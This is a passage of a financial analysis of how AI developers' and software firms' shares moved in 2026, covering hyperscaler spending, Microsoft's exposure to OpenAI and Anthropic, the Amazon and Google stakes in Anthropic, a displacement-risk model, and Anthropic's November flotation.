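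Part of the rest may come from the weak profit forecast. Investors may also have concluded that Amazon would have to spend at this level for years. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Cyprus Mail that Amazon had to invest this much "just to stay in the race". If the example company has to spend 20 more every year merely to keep growing at 4%, its free cash flow is 80 instead of 100, and its value falls from 2,500 to 2,000. Its shares fall by a fifth when investors learn this, even if the spending is the right decision because not spending would be worse.

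### The UBS downgrade

On 10 February UBS lowered its rating of US information technology shares from Attractive to Neutral. UBS's *Downgrading US information technology* gives three reasons: growth in the hyperscalers' capital expenditure would probably slow, uncertainty about software companies could linger, and shares in hardware makers looked expensive at 27.7 times expected profit, against a ten-year average of 20.

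The estimate that other commentators repeated most came from UBS and relates to the first reason. UBS expected the four developers and Oracle to have $700 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. It calculated that this would take almost 100% of their operating cash flow, compared with an average of 40% over the previous ten years.

Estimates for the four companies other than Oracle were lower, at $630 billion to $650 billion. The share of cash flow is also a forecast. Meta, Alphabet and Amazon together planned to spend about $505 billion, using the midpoint of each company's range, and their operations generated $420 billion in cash in 2025. UBS was therefore probably counting on higher cash flow in 2026, without which spending would exceed cash from operations.

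Companies in that position have to borrow, use savings or pay their shareholders less. Meta raised $29.9 billion of long-term debt in the last quarter of 2025 and Amazon $14.9 billion. Microsoft paid its shareholders $12.7 billion in that quarter, more than twice its free cash flow. None of them was short of money, and Alphabet held $126.8 billion in cash and securities. Oracle was in a weaker position. It had taken on about $250 billion of long-term data-centre leases, and its shares had lost half their value, according to Snyder (2026), in *What Price Is Right?*

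A free cash flow close to zero also makes the shares harder to value. The short formula would price such a company at almost nothing, so investors have to forecast when spending will fall and how much cash will remain. Amazon was worth about $2.2 trillion before its results, according to an estimate in Virginia Business. That was nearly 200 times its free cash flow for 2025, so almost all of the value depended on later years. Russ Mould of AJ Bell told the same outlet that the hyperscalers were changing from businesses that need few assets into ones that need a lot of capital.

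UBS's downgrade of the information technology sector covered only one of the four big spenders, Microsoft, though reports of it can give the impression that UBS was telling clients to sell them all. The S&P 500 classes Alphabet and Meta as communication services and Amazon as consumer discretionary, and UBS kept both sectors at Attractive. It expected a slowdown in spending to hurt suppliers, such as chipmakers, but thought the slowdown "could improve investor perceptions of those doing the spending".

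On 18 February UBS lowered communication services to Neutral too. This time it did cite pressure on free cash flow, as well as uncertainty about which of the many competing model developers would lead. OpenAI was also starting to sell advertising, the main business of Alphabet and Meta.

Both downgrades came after most of the falls. The first came after technology shares had recovered by 6% over two days, and the four developers' shares fell by between 0.1% and 1.8% that day. So UBS's notes are better evidence of how large investors were thinking than of what made the shares fall.

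### Amazon's reply

Jassy answered the critics in his annual letter to shareholders, published on 9 April. The Spokesman-Review reported that he accepted that free cash flow would suffer for a time, but compared this with the years when Amazon was building its original cloud business. That business made an operating profit of $45.6 billion in 2025, more than half of Amazon's total.

The argument's arithmetic is sound. Suppose a set of servers costs 80, and a company buys one set in the first year, two in the second and three in every later year. Each set starts earning the year after the company buys it and lasts five years. Each set still needs to bring in about 20 a year, once it starts earning, to break even. The table shows the company's yearly cash flow if each set brings in 25 a year, a good investment, and if each brings in 15, a bad one.

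| Year | Spending | Cash flow at 25 per set | Cash flow at 15 per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | −80 | −80 |
| 2 | 160 | −135 | −145 |
| 3 | 240 | −165 | −195 |
| 4 | 240 | −90 | −150 |
| 5 | 240 | −15 | −105 |
| 6 | 240 | +60 | −60 |
| 7 | 240 | +110 | −30 |
| 8 | 240 | +135 | −15 |

The good investment loses cash for five years, and the losses grow for as long as spending does. So Jassy is right that low free cash flow doesn't show that the money is wasted. But his reply doesn't show that the money is well spent, because the bad investment looks almost the same in the first two years. One past success at Amazon isn't enough to show that either. Virginia Business cites the companies that financed the internet's infrastructure around 2000, many of which earned only modest returns although the internet itself succeeded.

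Customer demand is better evidence. Jassy wrote in his letter that Amazon was earning revenue from new capacity as fast as it could install it, and that it could have grown faster with more. Microsoft and Alphabet also reported more demand than they could supply. This makes idle servers unlikely in the first year or two. It is weaker evidence about the fourth and fifth years, when all of these companies will have built far more capacity and may have to cut prices to fill it. Customer contracts reduce that risk, and Amazon expected, based on its contracts, to recover much of its 2026 spending in 2027 and 2028.

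Analysts at MoffettNathanson accepted part of this defence. They told Virginia Business that Amazon would not be spending $200 billion without signs of demand, but that "the margin of error is shrinking".

Amazon's shares rose more than 5% on the day of the letter, although the letter left the $200 billion plan unchanged. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy highlights AI growth in annual shareholder letter* (2026) suggests that new figures on the growth of Amazon's AI business were one possible reason. If so, investors responded in April much as they had to Meta in January, accepting high spending once they had better evidence of the income it would bring.

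## How a rival's success can hurt a listed AI developer

Heavy spending would have worried shareholders even if every AI laboratory had been doing equally well. But Anthropic was gaining ground in early 2026, which could hurt a listed developer that sold software Claude might replace or depended on income from OpenAI, and Microsoft did both.

### What Microsoft had to lose

Microsoft (2026) divides its results into three lines of business. The profits below are for October to December 2025. The last column is an inference from what each line sells.

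| Line of business | Main products | Operating profit | Likely effect of a tool like Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity and Business Processes | Office subscriptions, the Copilot assistant, LinkedIn, Dynamics business software | $20.6bn | Down if customers need fewer users or prefer Claude to Copilot; up if Microsoft can charge for agents of its own |
| Intelligent Cloud | Azure, server software | $13.9bn | Up if businesses run more AI on Azure; down if OpenAI buys less than it has promised |
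| More Personal Computing | Windows, Xbox, Bing | $3.8bn | Small |

Microsoft's office line earned 54% of its operating profit, and Cowork reads, edits and creates files, which is much of what people use Office for. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had argued that business applications would matter less as agents took over their logic. theCUBE Research applied that argument to Office, reasoning that nobody has to open Word if an agent can work on a document directly. The Claude model that Anthropic released on 5 February came with a PowerPoint plugin, which Fortune (2026) called a direct challenge to Copilot.

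Microsoft had more than 450 million paid business seats for its office software, 6% more than a year earlier. Revenue from the cloud version grew 14%, excluding currency movements, so revenue per seat must have risen by 7% or 8%. On its results call, Microsoft credited that rise to Copilot and to E5, its premium office package. So growth came at least as much from charging more per user as from adding users.

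Microsoft's Copilot assistant cost $30 per user per month and had 15 million paid seats, about 3% of the total for its office software. At that price, Copilot brought in $5.4 billion a year, or 4% of the office line's revenue, so Microsoft could give it away without losing much revenue at first. But selling it to another tenth of office users would bring in a further $16 billion a year. Investors who had counted on such growth had reason to worry about a better assistant from Anthropic.

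Ben Reitzes of Melius Research made this argument when he downgraded Microsoft's shares on 9 February. Ahmed's *Melius Downgrades Microsoft (MSFT) to Hold* (2026) quotes him as writing that Microsoft "may need to give Copilot away just to stay relevant". He added that heavier use of Copilot would take up processors that Azure could otherwise rent out, so defending the office business would slow the cloud business. Oninvest's *Microsoft stock received its second downgrade in a week. What went wrong?* (2026) reports that Reitzes was also puzzled that Microsoft had not raised its spending plans. He wanted more spending even though he had downgraded the shares partly because of Microsoft's low free cash flow.

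Faster growth at Azure could make up for slower growth at Office. Suppose each business line's value is proportional to its operating profit, with the same 8% discount rate and 4% growth as in the earlier example. If expected growth in the office line falls by one percentage point, that line loses a fifth of its value and Microsoft loses about 11%. If expected growth in the cloud line rises by one point, that line gains a third and Microsoft gains about 12%. On these assumptions, a more capable AI that had both effects would leave Microsoft worth roughly the same.

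The assumptions make the cloud business look better than it is, though. Renting out computing power takes far more equipment than selling office subscriptions, so the cloud line's share of free cash flow is probably much smaller than its share of profit. The cloud line also turned only 42 cents of every dollar of revenue into operating profit, compared with 60 cents for the office line. If a customer moves a dollar of spending from Office subscriptions to AI running on Azure, Microsoft's revenue stays the same but its profit falls by about 18 cents.

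Dubach (2026) wrote in *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* that investors were punishing Microsoft for its AI spending, for being well placed to profit from that spending, and for selling products that Claude plugins might disrupt. But being well placed to profit is not a reason to sell a company's shares. Dubach also counts Azure among the products under threat, but Azure rents out computing power, which plugins need and can't replace.

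### Copilot Cowork

Microsoft responded on 9 March by putting Anthropic's technology into its own product. Copilot Cowork uses a Claude model and the same surrounding software as Claude Cowork, but runs inside the customer's Microsoft account. There it can draw on emails, meetings and files under the company's existing security rules. Kahn (2026), in *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic’s AI*, describes the launch as partly an attempt to calm investors.

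Microsoft kept charging per user. It announced a bundle of its E5 office software, Copilot and tools for managing agents at $99 per user per month, compared with $60 for E5 alone. A customer moving 1,000 users from E5 to the bundle would pay $99,000 a month instead of $60,000. If the customer then cut 39% of those users, Microsoft would still receive at least as much as before. Higher prices can therefore offset a large loss of users, if customers accept them. Microsoft's costs would also rise, because it has to run the agents and presumably pays Anthropic for the model.

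Kahn puts the fall in Microsoft's shares since Claude Cowork's debut at more than 14%, but that includes the 10% drop after Microsoft's results, when investors were also worried about spending. Axios' *Microsoft launches AI tool that competes with Anthropic* (2026) therefore claims more than anyone can show when it describes Cowork as the product that "wiped hundreds of billions off Microsoft's market cap".

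### Companies that depended on OpenAI

Microsoft said about 45% of its $625 billion backlog came from OpenAI. That share is worth $281.3 billion, according to The Next Platform's *Microsoft Is More Dependent On OpenAI Than The Converse* (2026). Much of it came from OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of computing power, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft’s stock declines after Azure cloud growth dips below 40%* (2026).

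OpenAI could pay those bills only if its revenue grew very quickly or investors kept funding it. If it couldn't pay, Microsoft would lose the promised income but still have the servers. In the earlier example, servers that cost 80 and brought in 25 a year for five years gained their owner about 20. If OpenAI is the customer and stops paying after two years, the owner loses about 2 if other customers then pay 15 a year, and about 35 if nobody else wants the servers.

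According to its quarterly filing, Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI and had paid $11.7 billion of the $13 billion it had promised the company. Each $100 billion fall in OpenAI's value would reduce the value of that stake by roughly $27 billion, less than 1% of Microsoft's market value in February. Little of that loss would appear in Microsoft's profit, because its accounts follow OpenAI's net assets, not the price investors would pay for the company. GeekWire reports that Microsoft expected accounting losses as OpenAI spent its cash.

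Finally, Copilot ran mainly on OpenAI's models, so it could fall behind if they did. Berry (2026), in *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic’s Claude*, says Microsoft had already added Claude partly to depend less on OpenAI, although GPT models remained the default.

Oracle, which sells databases and rents out computing power, was more exposed. ERP Today's *Oracle Loads Up on AI Infrastructure* mentions a reported $300 billion contract with OpenAI. Oracle's total backlog was $523 billion at the end of November 2025, so OpenAI would account for about 57% of it if the backlog included the whole contract.

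Oracle had agreed to lease data centres for 15 to 19 years to supply such customers. TechRadar puts these commitments at $248 billion, and CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits* says they stood at $100 billion one quarter earlier. The $248 billion works out at $13 billion to $17 billion a year if spread evenly over the leases. Oracle's operations had generated $22.3 billion of cash over the previous 12 months, and it planned $50 billion of capital expenditure in its current financial year.

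If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe the rent. Oracle also had about $100 billion of long-term borrowings, and the credit-rating agencies Moody's and S&P had both given it a negative outlook, meaning they might lower its rating. The same shortfall at OpenAI that would slow Microsoft's growth could leave Oracle struggling to borrow. Two other customers, Meta and Nvidia, had signed new commitments in the autumn, which reduced the danger somewhat.

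SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, owned a stake in OpenAI. If a rival's success hurt OpenAI, SoftBank would lose mainly through a fall in the value of that stake, in proportion to its size. City AM reports that SoftBank's own shares fell just over 6% during the February selling and calls the group "heavily exposed to AI investments", but does not link the fall to OpenAI. SoftBank also controls the chip designer Arm, so its share price is poor evidence of what investors thought about OpenAI.

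### Evidence about investors' motives

The contracts, the stake in OpenAI and the profits of each business line are documented. The claim that shareholders sold because of them is an inference, although several analysts gave these reasons at the time.

Before the plugins were released, some commentators had already described how a rival's success could hurt a listed AI developer. On 28 January Rebecca Wettemann of the research firm Valoir told SiliconANGLE that Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI was becoming a major concern because Google and Anthropic were competing harder. Brent Thill of the investment bank Jefferies said people were asking whether OpenAI could earn enough to pay Oracle, Microsoft and its other suppliers. On 29 January Lee (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Has Lost Its AI Sparkle* that the story of the year so far was Google's success with consumers and Anthropic's with programmers.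 Microsoft also sells to programmers through GitHub Copilot, which had 4.7 million paid subscribers.

A rival's progress could therefore have contributed to the fall in Microsoft's shares on 29 January. The shares had already been falling for months. SiliconANGLE calculates that they were down 11% over three months, including the after-hours drop on 28 January, while the S&P 500 had gained 1%.

Brad Reback of the investment bank Stifel downgraded Microsoft the following week. His reasons included capacity shortages at Azure, and Barron's' *Microsoft Stock Gets a Rare Downgrade* also cites Google Cloud's growth and Anthropic's momentum. Oninvest dates the downgrade to 4 February. But the Barron's article discusses results Alphabet published after the market closed that day, so many investors probably learned of the downgrade on 5 February, when Microsoft's shares fell 5%. Anthropic released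 its new model the same day, and software shares in general fell as much as Microsoft's.

The Melius downgrade repeated the doubts about OpenAI. Financial Modeling Prep (2026) reports that Melius was not certain OpenAI would outperform Anthropic or Google. The downgrade had no visible effect on Microsoft's shares, which rose 3.1% that day along with other software shares. Reback and Reitzes explained clearly why a rival's success could hurt Microsoft, but nearly all analysts still recommended buying the stock.

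### When the winning laboratory is also a customer

Cloud companies can profit from whichever AI laboratory wins, because every laboratory needs computing power. More than 1,500 customers had already used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through Foundry, Microsoft's service for building AI applications. Anthropic had agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft had invested in Anthropic. Amazon and Alphabet also owned stakes in Anthropic.

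For cloud suppliers such as Microsoft, a rival's success is one of the less harmful reasons for OpenAI to miss its targets. If Anthropic took customers from OpenAI, it would need more servers and might use some that OpenAI no longer wanted. Microsoft would be in more trouble if businesses lost interest in AI altogether, because nobody would want the spare servers.

But the protection was incomplete. OpenAI's share of Microsoft's backlog was more than nine times Anthropic's commitment, and Anthropic could rent additional capacity from Amazon or Google instead. Amy Hood stressed on Microsoft's results call that the rest of the backlog was diverse and had grown 28%. If that remainder included all of Anthropic's $30 billion, it would have grown about 17% without Anthropic, so Microsoft looked less dependent on OpenAI partly because of a large order from another AI laboratory.

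An AI laboratory can keep growing while its rivals gain market share. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates weekly use of AI models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to different suppliers. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the share going to closed models from the four leading US laboratories fell from 64% to 23%. Use of those models still grew nearly fortyfold, because the whole market grew more than a hundredfold. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so market shares probably change faster there than among large companies. But OpenAI's suppliers needed it to pay its bills, which it could do while losing market share.

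### Taboga's argument about what customers buy

Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, studied how share prices reacted to two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. He argues that a company's losses from a new competitor depend on the company's place in the value chain, the series of businesses between a chip and the person using an AI assistant. They also depend on whether the company owns complementary assets, the other things a customer needs besides the model.

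A working AI service includes software that directs the model, tools such as web browsers and databases, current or private information, servers, and promises about security and reliability. A rival does not provide these just by releasing an excellent model. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, had to stop taking new subscribers within days because it lacked computing capacity. Customers also stay with a supplier because moving their data, settings and connected programs is costly, and banks or hospitals want a supplier they can hold responsible.

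According to Taboga, companies that control distribution, infrastructure or the customer relationship can even gain when models become cheaper, because this increases demand for what they sell. He compares this with free software in the 1990s. Microsoft was at first hostile to Linux, a free alternative to its own operating system, but later made money by supporting it on Azure.

Taboga acknowledges that these advantages have limits. For example, the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. He also presents his account as an interpretation of the price movements, not proof of their cause, because company results and other news affected shares on the same days.

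Taboga does not discuss February 2026. Unlike Chinese models such as Kimi K3, Anthropic's Cowork was an assembled product that included the directing software, the tools and links to customers' files. Anthropic was therefore competing in the part of the business that, in Taboga's account, protects large companies. Microsoft still had its customer contracts, security controls and the emails and documents stored in its systems. It used those assets for Copilot Cowork and licensed the rest from Anthropic.

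Amazon should have had the least to lose from the tool, because it sells little office software and its main AI business is renting out servers, which agents need. If Taboga's argument applies, Anthropic's success poorly explains why Amazon's shares fell further than Microsoft's in early February.

Alphabet competed with Anthropic more directly because it sold its own Gemini models as well as office software. But it had its own chips and data centres, a search engine, YouTube and a fast-growing cloud business, so it did not need the best model to keep its customers.

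Meta's advertising business depends on the people who use Facebook and Instagram, and a contract-reviewing plugin gives them no reason to leave. But Meta has no large cloud business, so it had little to gain when other companies used more AI. Anthropic's progress could hurt Meta mainly by making Meta's spending on models look less likely to pay off. The other three face the same risk, since a developer that spends billions on a model earns less from it if customers prefer a competitor's.

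Of the four, Microsoft had the most to lose from the tool itself. Consistent with this, its shares fell the most on 3 February, though by less than one percentage point more than Meta's, and later recovered alongside other software shares.

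## Why the gains from the tool did not show in listed shares

If Anthropic's tool was going to take business from Salesforce or Thomson Reuters, Anthropic's owners stood to gain. In February 2026 those owners were private investors, employees and a few large companies. Anthropic's shares were not listed on a stock exchange, so stock indexes did not include them. The indexes therefore fell by the losses investors expected at the older firms, with no offset for the gains they expected at Anthropic.

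Suppose the only company on a stock market is the software firm from the earlier example, worth 2,500, and a private start-up is worth 100. The start-up releases a tool, and investors cut the software firm's expected growth from 4% to 3%. Its shares fall to 2,000. If the start-up is now worth 800, the combined value of the two companies has risen from 2,600 to 2,800, but the stock index has fallen by 20%.

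The index doesn't recover when the start-up lists. The total value of listed companies rises from 2,000 to 2,800 that day, but index compilers adjust their calculation so that adding a company doesn't in itself change the index's level. Someone who owned the whole market has still lost 20% and can share only in the start-up's later growth.

Some of the gain goes to software customers instead of AI companies. When a customer cancels a subscription, it saves the money that the vendor loses. These savings are spread over thousands of businesses, and few of the savings are large enough to move a share price. More S&P 500 shares rose than fell on 3 February, which is consistent with this, but the investors who bought Walmart and energy companies that day were more likely looking for safety than for firms with big software bills.

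All of this can explain why the threatened firms fell without a matching rise elsewhere. It doesn't explain why Amazon and Alphabet fell even though both owned part of Anthropic.

### The February funding round

Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation on 12 February, the day the Nasdaq composite fell 2%. Its revenue was running at more than $14 billion a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Databricks raise billions more* (2026), so the new investors paid about 27 times revenue. Databricks, a private company that sells data software, raised money at a $134 billion valuation around the same time. Private investors were evidently still paying high prices for AI laboratories and some software companies, while public investors were looking "askance" at both, according to SiliconANGLE.

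A private company's valuation normally includes the cash it has just raised. On that basis, $30 billion of Anthropic's $380 billion valuation was money investors had just put in, and the rest of the company was worth $350 billion. Its gain in value since the previous funding round must have been less than $350 billion, because the company already had value at that point.

Olson put the losses of software and financial services companies in the week of 3 February at $300 billion, which is in the same range. Ford and Reinicke counted almost $1 trillion in losses over seven days for the companies in the software fund. Excluding Microsoft's loss on 29 January leaves roughly $640 billion, nearly twice the most that Anthropic can have gained.

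The totals cover different periods, however. The threatened firms' losses came within a few days, while Anthropic's valuation had grown since its previous funding round, helped by its coding tools. Investors usually take weeks to negotiate a deal of this size. They may have settled the price before 3 February, in which case it would reflect little or none of the market's sudden interest in the legal plugin.

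RELX's market value and Anthropic's valuation are also based on different kinds of price. Investors trade RELX shares throughout the trading day, and anyone who thinks the price is too high can sell. Anthropic's valuation is the price a few investors paid for new shares, multiplied by the total number of shares in the company. New shares in private companies often carry extra rights, such as getting money back first if the company fails, so the older shares may be worth less than that price.

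Even if gains and losses were measured perfectly, the threatened firms could lose far more than the AI laboratories gain. If a customer replaces $100 of software with a $20 AI tool that does the same job, the software vendor loses $100 of revenue, the AI laboratory gains $20 and the customer saves $80. The economy as a whole could still be better off.

### What Amazon and Alphabet stood to gain

When Anthropic listed in November, Amazon owned 14.6% of it and Google, Alphabet's main subsidiary, owned 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Amazon also held notes, which are loans it could exchange for shares under certain conditions. Exchanging all of them would have raised its stake to 23.6%. The two companies' stakes in February were probably somewhat different, because both invested more during the year and Anthropic issued shares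 to other investors, but the November figures are good enough for a rough calculation.

Amazon had about 10.7 billion shares outstanding at the end of January. The table shows how much a rise in Anthropic's value would add to each share before tax.

| Rise in Anthropic's value | Gain on a 14.6% stake | Per Amazon share | Gain on a 23.6% stake | Per Amazon share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $14.6bn | $1.36 | $23.6bn | $2.20 |
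| $200bn | $29.2bn | $2.72 | $47.2bn | $4.40 |
| $350bn | $51.1bn | $4.76 | $82.6bn | $7.69 |

Amazon's share price fell by about $44 from 3 to 13 February. Even the bottom right figure, which is calculated as if Anthropic had been worth nothing before the February round and Amazon had exchanged all its notes, is less than a fifth of that loss.

The gain Amazon recorded was much smaller. Amazon (2026) reported $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic for January to March, the quarter that included the funding round. That is less than $1.60 per share, or under 4% of what the shares lost in those nine trading days.

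Alphabet's 13.4% of the $350 billion valuation is $47 billion, again on the impossible assumption that the whole valuation was new. Its spending forecast on 4 February exceeded analysts' expectations by more than that. If Alphabet had been worth only as much as Amazon, about $2.2 trillion, a $47 billion gain would have added roughly 2% to its value.

Anthropic's progress also hurt Google and Amazon because they sell competing models, Gemini and Nova. A 2.3% drop in investors' valuation of Amazon's other businesses would cancel the whole $51.1 billion gain. A stake this small relative to its owner could soften a fall in the owner's shares but was unlikely to reverse it.

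Later in the year, the stake sharply increased Amazon's profit. Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026) reports $53.4 billion of other income for the second quarter, almost twice the company's operating profit and mainly from Anthropic. But shareholders have reason to count such a gain only once. In the formula for a share price, with an 8% discount rate, an extra $53 billion of yearly cash flow that keeps growing at 4% adds $1,325 billion to a company's value, while a single gain of $53 billion adds only $53 billion.

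Both companies also profit from supplying Anthropic. Anthropic promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. Those commitments average about $16.5 billion and $11 billion a year. Lichtenberg adds that 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who bought Claude through their Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud companies keep a fee on those sales.

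Listed companies therefore received a good deal of the money that Anthropic's success brought in, though much of it is revenue, from which they must pay for servers and electricity. Both spending commitments began after February, so shareholders who sold Amazon or Alphabet that month could only have guessed at their size. Still, the more Amazon and Alphabet gain from Anthropic's success, the less Anthropic's private ownership explains why their shares fell.

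### Displacement risk

Displacement risk is economists' term for the danger that newcomers will take income that existing shareholders and workers were counting on. Investors can protect themselves against much of the competition between listed companies by buying shares in all of them. If one carmaker takes customers from another, someone who owns both loses little. This protection fails when the newcomer is private or not yet founded.

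Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas built a model of this risk in 2012. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, applies their idea to AI in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026). In the earlier model, as Chen describes it, new companies keep entering the economy and displacing old ones. Shares in growing companies hold up better when this happens, so investors accept a lower average return on them in exchange for the protection.

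Chen replaces this gradual process with a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI. In his version, the leap makes the economy much richer but the typical investor poorer, because most of the gains go to the owners of private AI companies. Investors can't buy those companies, so they buy listed AI shares as a substitute.

The main example in the paper has three steps:

1. The leap raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical investor's share of it. The investor ends up with 0.5 × 1.5, or 75%, of what they had before.
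2. Money is worth more to people who have less of it. With the risk aversion that Chen assumes, an extra dollar becomes 1 / 0.75⁴, or about 3.2, times as valuable to the investor.
3. Listed AI companies pay 15% of all dividends before the leap and 32% after it. Total dividends also grow by 50%, so AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level. Other companies' dividends rise to only 1.2 times theirs.

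AI shares thus pay the most when investors most need the money, so investors are willing to pay more for them beforehand. The table shows Chen's prices as multiples of one year's dividends, excluding the possibility that the leap ends in human extinction.

| Chance of a leap each year | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

The model does not match what happened in February. Under the model, if the plugins had convinced investors that the yearly chance of a leap was 1% instead of 0.5%, AI shares should have risen by 71% and other shares by 20%, but shares in both the listed AI developers and the threatened firms fell.

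One reason is that the model has no threatened firms. Even companies outside AI pay higher dividends after the leap, and lose only relative to the rest of the economy. Adding companies whose dividends shrink would bring the model closer to what happened to RELX and Thomson Reuters. It would not explain Amazon's fall, because Amazon is an AI company in Chen's sense and should have become more attractive as protection.

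In the model, the price of AI shares falls if investors decide that a leap is less likely, or that the government would share out the gains from one. It also falls if they think extinction is more likely, because no share pays anything afterward. At a 1% yearly chance of a leap, raising the risk that the leap ends in extinction from zero to 20% cuts the price from 26.5 to 20.5 times dividends. A contract-reviewing plugin seems unlikely to have led investors to any of these conclusions.

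AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen identifies some of its faults in a preface written without AI. One proposition, on whether people would choose to block AI development, is wrong as stated. The share prices above don't depend on that proposition, but they depend on assumptions about the leap that nobody can check, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

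Chen argues that the extra price of AI shares would largely disappear if investors could buy private AI capital directly. A listing by Anthropic makes some of that capital available, so his argument implies that listed AI shares should lose some of their appeal as a substitute.

### The flotation in November

Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. It had originally planned to charge between $70 and $78, according to Reuters' *Wall St slides as Anthropic's debut fails to revive AI trade optimism* (2026). Trading began on 19 November, and the price moved a great deal over the next two weeks:

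| Date | Anthropic's share price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 Nov, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 Nov, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 20 Nov, close | About $89 | +7% |
| 24 Nov, close | $81.91 | −1% |
| 25 Nov, lowest price | $73.85 | −11% |
| 3 Dec, close | $121.04 | +46% |

Anthropic's shares fell below $83 before the market opened on 24 November, according to Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). They dropped as low as $75.61 that day before recovering most of the way, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). The last two prices in the table come from *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site 快科技.

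Anthropic is usually valued at $1.5 trillion at the offer price. But Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were 14.6% of the company, which implies a total of about 13.3 billion shares, worth $1.1 trillion at that price. The higher figure presumably includes shares that Anthropic might have to issue later, for example to employees with options. By either figure, Anthropic's value had at least roughly tripled since February, though part of the increase was new money from investors.

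Almost all of that growth took place before the public could buy a share. Someone who owned every listed company from February to November received only the part that came through the stakes and contracts of Amazon, Alphabet and other listed investors. This is good evidence that a stock index can miss most of a winner's gains. The prices of other AI companies in November are more useful for judging whether the missing gains had anything to do with the fall in AI developers' shares.

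Investors had hoped that Anthropic's listing would lift those prices. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) reports that it was widely seen as a stand-in for AI shares in general. But on 19 November Nvidia lost an early gain of nearly 5% and closed down 3.3%, and its rival AMD fell about 7.7%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026). CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, also fell steeply.

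That is the direction Chen's argument implies, because substitutes for Anthropic's shares would lose value once investors could buy the shares themselves. But most other shares fell too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic's record IPO*, reports that 92% of S&P 500 companies closed lower. Health care was one of the two worst sectors, though health-care shares were never a substitute for Anthropic's. Xinhua attributes the day's selling mainly to fears that the Federal Reserve would keep raising interest rates, and higher rates increase the discount rate for every company.

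AMD had its own bad news when an investment fund linked to the research outlet Hunterbrook announced that it was betting against the shares. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital, said Nvidia was in a "crisis situation".

Ellerbroek also offered a simpler link between the flotation and the falls. He said in The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (2026) that the money going into Anthropic "is coming from somewhere". Investors who wanted part of an $81 billion share sale had to use cash or sell something else, and many would have sold other AI shares to avoid holding too much in one industry. Such selling would push down Nvidia's shares even if nobody had bought them as protection against an AI leap. However, Ellerbroek warned against reading much into the day's prices.

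Chipmakers had been falling for weeks. Nvidia was down 39% and Intel 50% since 6 October, when the S&P 500 reached its record high. James Reilly of the research firm Capital Economics wrote that Anthropic's successful share sale amid these falls showed that parts of the AI industry "no longer move as one", according to Lichtenberg. But they did move together on 20 November, the day he wrote this, when Anthropic fell 8.5% as investors sold AI shares generally, according to *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026). If investors had seen Anthropic mainly as taking profits from the rest of the industry, its shares should have suffered less when the others fell.

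Anthropic's share price was also an unreliable measure of what investors thought the company was worth. The shares sold to the public were about 7% of the total, and 快科技 attributes part of the volatility to how few were available to trade. Investors had traded about 2.3 billion shares by 3 December, more than twice the number sold in the flotation. The Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported that on 4 December the price reached a new high of $124.17 and fell back to $114.44 within 17 minutes of the market opening (*Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*, 2026).

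The nine months between the tool's release and the listing weaken the test further. By November, Anthropic's share price reflected every product it had released since, so it can't be used to work out how much the legal plugin was worth in February. The listing was also no surprise. SiliconANGLE asked on 13 February whether Anthropic would go public that year, and from then on investors who expected to be able to buy its shares soon had less reason to hold substitutes. Any effect on other AI shares would therefore have been spread over the months before the listing, with only a small part left for 19 November.

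## How selling spread from one group of shares to the other

Amazon's share price can fall even if nobody has changed their mind about the company. Investors may sell a fund that holds Amazon, or sell Amazon shares to cover a loss on Salesforce. Some market observers thought this was happening in February. Gupta (2026), a strategist at J.P. Morgan Private Bank, wrote on 6 February that the market was "selling indiscriminately" and taking the hyperscalers down with software.

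Gupta found that shares in the ten largest S&P 500 companies moved together more closely than about 99% of random groups of ten from the index. That shows how easily a fall could spread, but not why. Shares also move together when companies depend on the same thing, and most of those ten earn a lot of their money from AI. Evidence about who was selling, and what else they sold, is more useful for explaining the spread.

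### Selling a whole basket

The iShares software fund trades on an exchange like a single share. If many people sell it at once, its price can drop below the value of the shares it holds. Trading firms then buy the cheap fund, sell the shares inside it and keep the difference. They sell Microsoft along with Salesforce because the fund holds both, regardless of what investors think of Microsoft.

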